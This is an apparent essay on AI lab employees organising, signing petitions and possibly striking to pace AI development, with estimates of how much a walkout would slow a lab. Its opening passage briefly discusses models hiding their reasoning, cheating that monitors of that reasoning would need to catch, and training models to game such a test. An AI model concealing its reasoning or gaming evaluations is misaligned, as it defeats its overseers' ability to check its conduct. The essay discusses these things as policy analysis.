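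An agreement to refuse only looped transformers would have the same problem as a red line, because a company could hide a model's reasoning in some other way. The groups might do better to specify a result, such as how often someone reading a model's reasoning must notice when it cheats. Evaluators could test this by giving the model chances to cheat. This would cover designs nobody has thought of yet, but the two sides would have to agree on the test and the passing score, and a company might train its models to do well on the test.

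If Anthropic does start building, its staff group has to strike just when the company is about to pull ahead and members who own shares stand to gain from staying at work. OpenAI's group can threaten to drop its own refusal if they don't strike, but that wouldn't recover the months OpenAI had lost. The agreement should therefore take effect early, probably when a company starts training a large looped model, because a strike at release would come too late to stop much.

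Altman's claim that Anthropic will build the model first might also be wrong. Executives at each lab can honestly believe that the other is about to do something reckless, and neither can easily check. If the Anthropic group could truthfully say that it knew of no plan to build the model, the call might weaken Altman's case for building it, even if the group didn't promise to strike.

Alexander concedes that a deal between two labs has limited value on its own, because labs outside it, such as Meta or DeepSeek, could still build the looped transformer. He hopes other companies would adopt the agreement as a standard or a government would use it as a starting point. In the extreme case, he imagines two staff groups negotiating the beginnings of a pause. He also admits that the example may be borderline legal.

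### The organisations that exist

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which Pamela Mishkin announced two days after Coxon resigned, is the closest thing so far to what Alexander describes. According to The Irish Times, it began as a small, informal "skunk works project" to create "stronger safeguards". Alexander writes that it already supports interested employees and is looking into other ways to organise them.

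Neither account gives the number of members, the labs they work for or the name of any founder, except possibly Mishkin, who may only have announced the coalition. Their descriptions would fit anything from a few former employees running a group chat to several hundred current researchers. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the coalition has presented demands to a company or called a stoppage. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers as leading the unrest at their companies. If some of them joined, even a small coalition could have considerable leverage.

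The closest existing case of AI lab staff threatening to refuse work is at Google DeepMind. Its UK staff decided in May to unionise, partly out of concern about the company supplying AI tools to militaries, as Andrias describes in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. DeepMind staff have also threatened "research strikes" over military work. Their dispute is about who uses the models, so it is little evidence of whether they would strike to slow research down.

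Worker groups at different companies have also acted together. In February, groups representing staff at Amazon, Google and other companies issued a joint statement, *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (published by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, 2026), opposing the Pentagon's demand that AI developers drop major safety guardrails. They called on Congress to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. A joint statement is much easier to arrange than a deal in which each group would strike to keep its side of the bargain, but it suggests that staff at rival companies can find one another and agree on a text.

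Lab employees would have few colleagues with union experience. Only 1.3% of workers in US professional and technical services belong to a union, compared with 6% across the private sector. Andrias, a professor of labour law at Columbia University, says the usual explanation is that tech workers are well paid and identify with their company's mission. She argues that attachment to the mission can also unite them, because people who took a job believing it would benefit society feel betrayed when the employer acts against that belief. That seems plausible for researchers who joined a lab because of its promises about safety.

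### Making company promises believable

Alexander thinks a staff organisation would be useful even to employees who trust their leaders, and perhaps especially to them. A company might promise to stop development if its models become too dangerous. Stopping could then mean giving up a lead or a great deal of revenue, so outsiders have reason to doubt the promise from the start. If staff would investigate a breach and protest loudly, the company would have more to lose by breaking the promise, and governments and rival labs would have more reason to believe it.

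Anthropic withdrew a promise of this kind in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous models. In the earlier version, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

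Anthropic changed the policy openly, so nobody needed a whistleblower to discover it, but the staff had no organisation that could block the change. Such an organisation could have bargained in advance for, say, three months' notice of any change that weakened the policy and a vote by research staff before it took effect. The right to vote on changes would probably have been more useful than a plan for punishing breaches, since the company could rewrite the policy instead of breaching it.

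But the staff might have voted in favour, since anyone who holds the view Coxon attributed to his former colleagues has reason to oppose pausing alone. A staff group can't make a promise more believable if its members don't want the company to keep it. If OpenAI's staff had agreed to stop work in the same circumstances, the vote might have been different, because Anthropic's employees would have had less reason to fear that a pause would put OpenAI ahead.

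Staff could more easily enforce a narrower promise. On 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding access for outside evaluators, KJZZ reports. One of the dismissed researchers has since said he fears OpenAI will use the firings as an excuse to cut ties with METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. OpenAI says it is still committed to bringing in evaluators. Alexander suggests that staff demand evaluators with the same access as employees by a fixed date. Employees could see whether the evaluators had arrived and what they could examine, which would be hard for outsiders to check. The company could also keep this promise without pausing its research, so it would have less reason to resist.

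The staff group would need to be willing to embarrass its own company. That could be difficult shortly before a stock market listing, when a public row over safety might reduce the value of members' shares. If the group stayed silent about one breach, outsiders would have less reason to trust the next promise it endorsed.

### Drift towards pay and job security

Sceptics point out that workers often organise over dangers to themselves but much less often over dangers to others. A group that started with safety might gradually come to spend most of its time on pay and job security, because new members bring it those problems.

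Recent organising in the industry gives this objection some support. More than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the company's collection of data on how they use their computers, which it uses to train AI. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), an organiser in London says that colleagues had long seen high pay with some chance of being laid off as a fair deal, but that the monitoring and the company's lack of respect for them had changed their minds. In Gazetteer SF's *specialize or die*, Stephen McMurtry of the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff at Google's parent company, describes joint action as the most important thing tech workers can do for their job security.

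Alexander's choice of recursive self-improvement as a first issue has the same weakness. Some researchers would join because they feared losing their jobs to AI, and others because they feared losing control of it. The company could offer everyone three years of guaranteed pay and automate the research anyway. Those worried about their jobs might accept, leaving too few people for an effective strike.

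Andrias answers this kind of worry with the example of American car workers, who turned low-wage jobs into middle-class ones and whose union leaders later supported the civil rights movement. The Alphabet Workers Union also signed the February statement on military AI, despite its interest in job security. So a union can care about more than pay. But supporting civil rights didn't require car workers to make fewer cars, whereas a slowdown at an AI lab would hold back the product that gives members' shares their value.

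Some job-security demands would also make it easier for employees to act on safety. A researcher would risk less by objecting to a dangerous project if the employer could dismiss people only for just cause and had to prove its reasons to an independent arbitrator. Severance pay and help with visas would make it easier to refuse work. A safety group might therefore have good reasons to spend its first year on ordinary union demands like these.

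The group could guard against drift by staying small and admitting only people who share its aims. This fits Alexander's plan not to seek official recognition, since an unrecognised group doesn't have to represent the whole workforce. But a small group may leave out many of the people who run the training, which would weaken any strike. A group could instead recruit widely for campaigns on pay and dismissal, and let a smaller number of members make separate promises about safety work. The company would then know that only those members had agreed to strike over safety.

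## What AI researchers have signed so far, and what followed

AI lab employees have signed several petitions asking an employer or a government to act. Signers of a refusal pledge instead promise to withhold their own work. Technology workers and AI researchers have signed two well-known refusal pledges, one about government databases and one about weapons. Neither concerns the speed of AI development, and the conditional pledge on that subject is still untested.

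| Document | Date | Signers | What they asked of others | What they promised to do themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never Again | December 2016 | More than 2,800 technology workers | Nothing specific | Refuse to build databases for targeting people by race, religion or national origin |
| Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons | July 2018 | About 2,400 people and 160 organisations at launch | Governments should outlaw the weapons | Take no part in developing, making, trading or using them |
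| Right to Warn | June 2024 | 13 current and former lab staff | AI companies should let staff criticise them over risks | Nothing |
| We Will Not Be Divided | February 2026 | 957 Google and OpenAI staff by 4 March | Both companies should refuse two military uses of their models | Nothing |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | 1,386 by the autumn | The US government should support work on ways to pace AI development | Nothing |

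A change that follows a letter may have had other causes. The evidence that the letter contributed would be stronger if an executive cited the staff's objections as a reason for the decision, or if the change matched the request and had no other obvious explanation.

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 comes closest to meeting that standard. Thousands of employees protested against this Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage automatically. Management let the contract lapse and published ethical principles for AI, as Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* recounts. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff at the time that the backlash had been terrible for the company. But the pressure had gone beyond signatures, since about a dozen employees had resigned and nine engineers had refused to build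 a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military work. Maven is therefore good evidence that staff pressure can work, but weaker evidence that petitions alone can.

### The right to criticise an employer

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published Right to Warn on 4 June 2024. Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill, and the New York Post (2024) reported that eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. They argued that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They asked the companies to drop contract terms that forbid criticism over risks, to promise not to retaliate, and to support an anonymous way to raise concerns. They accepted that trade secrets should remain confidential.

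Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed Right to Warn, took his biggest risk before the letter appeared. When he left OpenAI that spring, he refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. He later learned that he could keep them. At least one other signer's career seems to have survived. Daniel Ziegler signed the letter under his own name, and two years later a Daniel M. Ziegler, presumably the same person, signed Pacing the Frontier as a member of Anthropic's technical staff.

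OpenAI had already told former employees in late May that it would release them from these agreements, after the news site Vox reported on them. The June letter can't have caused the release, although Kokotajlo's earlier refusal may well have contributed. California gave whistleblowers at the labs legal protection in September 2025. The signers had helped make the case for such a law, but so had many others.

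More than two years later, Google DeepMind had still not fully met the letter's first demand. On 21 October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, who had just resigned from the company, posted a clause from his contract that forbade him ever to criticise it. He said he had formally complained about it in September and nothing had changed. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. A spokesperson then said that the company had recently removed the lifetime ban from contracts for new staff, but existing contracts stayed as they were. Google may have started making these changes before Kirsch's post, but the timing suggests that publicity about one specific clause influenced the company more than the general letter had.

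### An appeal to two rival companies

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. On 26 February, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, We Will Not Be Divided, urging their own leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and refuse the same two uses (quoted in Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

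The signers accused the government of making each company afraid that the other would give in, a tactic they said could work only while nobody knew where the others stood. This is the assurance problem again, now between companies. A petition can help even though it binds nobody, because an OpenAI executive who knows that hundreds of Google employees oppose the Pentagon's terms has a little more reason to think Google might refuse them too.

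The number of signers grew quickly. The Decoder gave an early count of nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google. By the following Monday, there were 96 at OpenAI and 691 at Google, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. Kim (2026), in the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, put the total at 957 by 4 March. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees that month, so its 96 signers were roughly 2% of staff. Signers had to prove they had a work email address, which, as with a conditional pledge, left a possible trace on the employer's servers.

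OpenAI's leaders seemed to agree with the letter at first. Within a day, Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), the company wanted to enforce those lines by keeping its models in the cloud rather than on weapons, and by having researchers with security clearances track how the military used the models. Altman may have been responding to his staff, but Dario Amodei's refusal had already forced every rival to take a position.

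OpenAI signed a supply agreement with the Pentagon after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Kim reports that OpenAI added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance when critics said the military could use its models to spy on civilians. The signers had asked OpenAI to refuse only two uses, not all military work, so the ban gave them part of what they wanted, at least on paper. The staff letter was part of the public dispute that preceded the ban, so it probably deserves some credit, though nobody can say how much. Clubic reports lasting doubts about whether the safeguards would survive changes in the law.

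The letter also did not stop the government from designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had mostly reserved for Chinese firms. Some staff at rival companies later supported Anthropic in a court brief, which they signed in a personal capacity. At least one person went much further than the petition had asked. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left the company over the dispute, according to Fortune (2026).

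In April Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon. The next day Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, stopped working in protest, using sick leave and holiday. Her job was to help electricity grids route power more efficiently, and she had no part in military projects. She resigned in October after concluding that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said in an interview quoted in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Her one-person stoppage is one of the few known cases of a lab employee withholding work on principle while still employed.

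### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

Pacing the Frontier, published on 28 July 2026, has far more signers from the frontier labs than any earlier petition about AI risk. Its signers asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. They did not define these tools, which would presumably include ways for one country or company to check that another had slowed down, and rules about who decides when to slow and by how much.

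The government could already delay the release of a finished model. Export controls had led to two Anthropic models being suspended for several weeks that summer, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. But a lab can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one, so blocking releases would not necessarily slow the research that worried the signers.

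The request did not include an immediate slowdown, though some people have described it as if it did. CNN's report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), opened by describing an appeal to slow AI development. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher who signed while at OpenAI, later wrote that she and the others had asked the government "to pace AI development", which also goes further than the text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want to have the option.

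Mowshowitz thinks the wording was skilful because people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come, or sharing any particular view of the danger. He called it the most important open letter in years and said it raised his hopes for human survival. Because the wording is so broad, a signature is weak evidence of what the signer would support next. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

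### Who signed, and how many

The organisers, with help from the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had 1,134 names on the first day. The total reached 1,224 by the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. Wang gave a figure of 1,386 in a post she wrote before OpenAI dismissed her around the start of October. About four-fifths of those people had therefore signed on the first day, and only 62 joined after 2 August, a period that probably included much of September's unrest. Most people willing to sign may already have done so, but the organisers may instead have stopped looking for signatures, so the slow growth is poor evidence that concern had levelled off.

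Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, including Chris Olah and Jack Clark. OpenAI's signers included its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Other signers listed on the petition's website include Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and two senior figures at Google, Jasjeet Sekhon and Anca Dragan. Mowshowitz does not list Altman among the OpenAI signers, but Altman said in a podcast the same day that the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare.

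Wang guessed that the signers made up about 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees. With 1,386 signers, this implies a total workforce of about 13,900 to 17,300. Andrew Trask's earlier count came to 4% at the three largest employers, because he used LinkedIn's much higher headcounts. If OpenAI still had the 4,500 employees it reportedly had in March, nearly 8% of them would have signed, instead of 3.3%. The true share across the labs is probably between 4 and 10%, and any more exact figure depends on which headcounts are used.

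For a refusal, it matters more which employees signed. The copy of the list that akrolsmir made on 28 July includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, who could do little to slow research. But it includes OpenAI's pretraining systems lead and at least four of his colleagues in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. A lab would struggle to replace people like these. Many other signers gave no job title, so the list doesn't show how many capabilities researchers signed, or that any of them would stop work.

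Two of the employers endorsed the petition. Anthropic said it supported the text. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond.

Organising may have been riskier than signing. Wang was one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, and all three were central to the petition, according to a comment Mowshowitz reproduces. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Wang's signature seems unlikely to have been the reason, since the company's chief scientist had signed the same text.

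### What changed afterwards

In June, before the petition, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. When it endorsed the petition, Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement from that month. Its leaders were already asking for roughly what their staff then requested, so the petition can hardly have changed their position.

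OpenAI slowed some of its work that summer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes the partial pause to the Hugging Face breach. The breach is a much more convincing cause than the petition, which did not ask OpenAI to pause anything. Pachocki later wrote that no lab had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He had signed the petition, but the breach had also given him an obvious reason to write this.

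The petition may have had more effect on how politicians discussed the problem. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to immediately set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Their phrase "initiatives to pace the frontier of AI development" is nearly the petition's title, and the borrowing looks deliberate. However, they addressed the companies, whereas the petition's signers had looked to the federal government.

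The federal government has given staff little of what they asked it for. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls on models, teams to check those controls, and independent audits among its main measures. These could make development safer, but they don't control its pace. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In October the president set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in 120 days.

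A separate federal framework for frontier models might come closer to what the signatories requested, but the government had not published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If the government eventually adopts a pacing mechanism, the petition will be only one of several possible causes, alongside the summer's security breaches and the executives' own lobbying.

The petition's most direct effect was to show staff how many of their colleagues supported it. Before 28 July, an OpenAI researcher who worried about automated research might have guessed that a few dozen colleagues agreed, but afterwards she could look up hundreds of them. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish this sort of common knowledge. Organisers could also use the list to find people who might do more.

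Some signers did do more. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and Julie Steele called publicly for a slowdown while working at OpenAI. Kirsch and Liguori had also signed before leaving Google in October, though they left over military work. The petition probably didn't lead any of them to act. More likely, people who were already uneasy were more willing both to sign and to take a larger risk later.

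Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, is more optimistic about what staff can achieve by objecting. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that companies respond partly because many people inside them want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear losing talent. His argument fits Project Maven, where employees did start to leave. It gives less reason to expect much from a petition that the employers themselves endorsed, since nobody would have quit in protest over its contents.

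### Promises to refuse work

The Never Again pledge appeared in December 2016, after Donald Trump suggested during his campaign that he might create a register of Muslims. Signers promised not to help build government databases for targeting people by race, religion or national origin. They also promised to push for the destruction of risky data, and to resign if their employer forced them to take part in misuse of data that they could not stop. They recalled IBM's part in the Holocaust, when the Nazis used its punch-card machines to sort census records.

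The pledge committed its signers to a real sacrifice, but it was never directly tested, because the government never commissioned such a register. Several large technology companies said that month that they would not build one. There is no public record of a signer refusing an assignment or resigning because of the pledge. The companies may have spoken up partly because of their staff, but journalists were also asking whether they would build a register, and the companies lost no business by refusing a contract that nobody had offered.

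Later disputes exposed a weakness in the pledge's wording. In 2018, technology workers protested against contracts with US immigration agencies that involved systems sorting people mainly by immigration status. Signers could reasonably disagree about whether this amounted to targeting by national origin. The pledge had no third party to decide for everyone, so each signer had to judge the case alone.

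The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organised the July 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding to do so. Google DeepMind (then called DeepMind) signed as an organisation, and its three founders signed as individuals. Elon Musk also signed, years before he started xAI. Few of the signers can have given anything up by signing. DeepMind's founders had reportedly insisted on a ban on military uses when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and Clearpath Robotics, another corporate signer, had publicly ruled out such weapons that same year.

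It is hard to judge whether Google DeepMind has kept its 2018 pledge, which covers only weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, and fourteen months later it announced the classified Pentagon contract. Neither step necessarily breaks the pledge, and Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles and its rules on acceptable use. There is no public evidence of a breach, but there is also little reason to expect that one would become public, because outsiders can't inspect a classified contract and the pledge doesn't provide for inspections or penalties.

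Reports on the resignations of Kirsch and Liguori do not mention the 2018 pledge, and no other signer appears to have publicly refused work because of it. Some may have quietly turned down jobs or projects. Others may have kept the pledge without it affecting their choices, because they never considered working for a weapons company.

### What the biologists gave up

Some biologists have abandoned their work towards mirror life, meaning cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use only one. Mirror-image proteins could make longer-lasting drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A complete mirror bacterium could be catastrophic for a similar reason. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, few natural predators could digest it, and it might spread through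 people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists set out this danger in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell but stopped before the article was published. She and her co-authors had reached their view during a long technical review. Nobody enforces the informal moratorium that followed, but no laboratory is publicly known to be trying to make a mirror bacterium.

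The biologists had it much easier than AI researchers would. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so no company was earning money from one and nobody was about to build the first one. The field was small and depended on a few funders. Adamala could turn to other work on synthetic cells and keep her job, whereas an AI researcher who resigned might lose several million dollars in shares.

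The biologists also had a fairly clear place to stop. They could keep making mirror-image molecules for medicine as long as they didn't assemble a living cell, although people in the field disagree about which steps come too close. AI has no such obvious boundary, because each model is somewhat more capable than the last, and the skill that lets it find flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers. The people best placed to build a mirror cell also largely agreed that nobody should, while the signers of Pacing the Frontier disagree about whether pacing would help.

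The closest equivalent in AI would be a technique that no lab relies on yet and that staff could refuse to work on while continuing their other research. The looped transformer in Alexander's example might qualify if researchers agreed to avoid it before any company built products around it. They would still need to persuade companies that expected to gain from it within months, whereas the biologists gave up something nobody expected to have for years.

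## Whether a refusal would slow anything: replaceable staff and labs that carry on

A refusal would slow AI development only if it slowed progress at the lab whose staff refused and other labs didn't soon make up for it. Supporters stress that good researchers are scarce. Sceptics point out that the lab would still have its computing power, remaining staff and AI agents, and that rival labs would carry on.

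### What a researcher is worth to a lab

*Researchers United?*, published by Brookings in early 2025, argues that the people who build AI may have more power over it than chief executives do. Its author, a venture capitalist who had invested in AI for more than a decade, was once told by an accomplished technologist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The author thought the number had since grown, but that very few people could extend what the best models do. The paper cites the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023 and got their dismissed chief executive back as evidence of AI builders' leverage.

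Pay since then supports the claim that these people are scarce. In the summer of 2025, Meta's offers could exceed $100 million for the first year and reach $300 million over four years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025) reports that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. He didn't accept at first but had moved to Meta by October, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* In one week in June 2026, Google learned it was losing Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, to Anthropic, according to *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026).

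Executives take such losses hard. After several researchers left for Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote in a memo quoted by TechSpot that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said leaders were working around the clock to talk to staff with outside offers and were revising pay. By the start of 2026, OpenAI had paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees' stock options vest sooner, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

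But a researcher can be worth a great deal of money to a company without having much effect on its pace. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on computing, and one researcher makes that computing 1% more productive. She is worth $200 million a year, yet without her the research would run only about 1% slower. The company may also be paying her partly to keep her from joining a competitor, and a striker who doesn't join one poses no such threat.

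The Brookings author also acknowledges that executives control the training budgets, which can run to billions of dollars, and that when people resign because they can't change the company's direction, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

### How much research a walkout would cost

In a simple model, a lab's research output is proportional to its labour raised to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, losing a tenth of the researchers cuts output by a tenth. If *a* is smaller, output falls by less, because the remaining staff and the computing power partly make up for the people who left.

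| Share of researchers who stop | Output lost if *a* = 0.3 | If *a* = 0.5 | If *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 10.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 29.3% | 42.6% |

If *a* is 0.5, a 20% walkout cuts output by about 11%, because the square root of 0.8 is 0.894. A six-month walkout would then delay the lab by about 19 days, which is modest given that a fifth of its researchers would go without pay for those six months.

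Nobody knows the value of *a*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries account for about a third of the cost of training models. A lab that divides its budget sensibly between people and computing should have an *a* near the share it spends on people. If that share is a third, a 20% walkout would reduce output by about 7%.

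Whether a refusal would slow anything also depends on how easily computing can replace people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage rise in computing per employee when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing. A value well above 1 means that computing replaces people easily, and zero means that it can't replace them at all.

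Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and roughly zero when they counted the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the scale of its best model. If salaries make up a third of research costs, a 20% walkout would cut research effort by about 7% at the higher estimate, and by the full 20% at zero, because a fifth of the experiments would have nobody to run them.

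Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every lab spent a third as much on research computing as on training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments made up about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their result for large experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training spending changed over the decade.

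People who fear recursive self-improvement have a particular reason to think a walkout would matter. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a lab with the same total computing as today's labs but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who thinks this lab would make far less progress should also expect a large number of automated researchers to make far more. Roughly the same reasoning suggests that if adding researchers would speed up progress a great deal, removing them should slow it noticeably. A sceptic who thinks only computing matters can dismiss the walkout, but should then worry less about AI automating the research.

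The model leaves out several things that would shorten the delay. Managers would drop their least promising projects first, and according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. Labs also hire quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a lab that lost a fifth of its staff would return to its old size in two and a half to four months. It would still be smaller than it would have been without the walkout, and the new hires would need time to learn.

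Computing power would also keep growing during the walkout. According to estimates in the same paper, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year, while the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold. If the computing used for training grows as fast as the stock of chips, roughly half of progress comes from added computing power. A walkout that slowed only the work on algorithms would then delay the lab's models by about 9 days instead of 19.

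On the other hand, the model treats research as a smooth flow, but a training run depends on code, data, working hardware and people who can tell when something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. If the only three people who understand one part of a run stop work together, the loss could be much greater than their share of the staff would suggest.

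### A dozen senior people or hundreds of colleagues

In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers who all contribute equally, and with *a* at 0.5, a strike by 12 of them would cut output by 0.6%. If each of those 12 contributed as much as ten ordinary colleagues, the loss would be about 5.6%. A strike by 300 ordinary researchers in that second case, with the 12 still working, would cut output more, by nearly 15%.

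The dozen can also agree quickly and in private, and an executive can't easily replace someone who knows from experience why the last three large training runs nearly failed. Their refusal could do the most damage just before or during such a run. The lab would be much less vulnerable a few months later, after other people had read the code and learned from their mistakes.

But a company can also win over a dozen people one at a time, and if four accepted its offers, the strike would lose a third of its members. It can't easily do this with three hundred people. Each of them would be easier to replace, but the colleagues who would normally cover for them would be on strike too. The company would also find it hard to blame the dispute on a few difficult people. The strongest group would probably combine a few senior people with most of the team that runs large training jobs.

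If staff refuse to work on one project but continue with the rest, the lab may shift its computing to those other projects. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

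Management imposed those restrictions, and the affected researchers were willing to work on other models. If staff refused to train one model, the lab might similarly use the chips on another. The figures measure computing use rather than progress, so research may still have suffered if the other work was less valuable. They suggest that a refusal should cover a type of work, or a use of computing power, rather than a named model.

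### What AI already does inside the labs

AI agents are the newest reason to doubt that researchers are indispensable. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

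An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, regardless of how much it achieves. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. People set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

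How much a walkout slows a lab depends on whether the agents keep working after the people who direct them leave. For a rough calculation, suppose, very generously, that an agent-workday equals a human workday. If a fifth of the researchers leave and their colleagues take over their agents, the lab loses only about 5% of its total labour, and output falls by 2.5% with *a* at 0.5. If the agents stop too, because nobody else has time to direct them, the lab loses the full 20% and output falls by about 11%, as before.

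Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

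Claude does best when people have already set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude sped it up about threefold, and by April 2026 about 52-fold, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, compared with 23% for two human researchers over about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

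Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments because a researcher had gone off course, and had a model judge whether Claude's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. By April, Claude's suggestion won 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. When the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. This suggests that a lab could replace an engineer who carries out well-specified experiments much more easily than someone who knows which experiments are worth running.

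All of these measures come from companies that sell the tools, and some rely on the companies' own models as judges. The companies state caveats, which counts in their favour, but outsiders can't check the underlying data.

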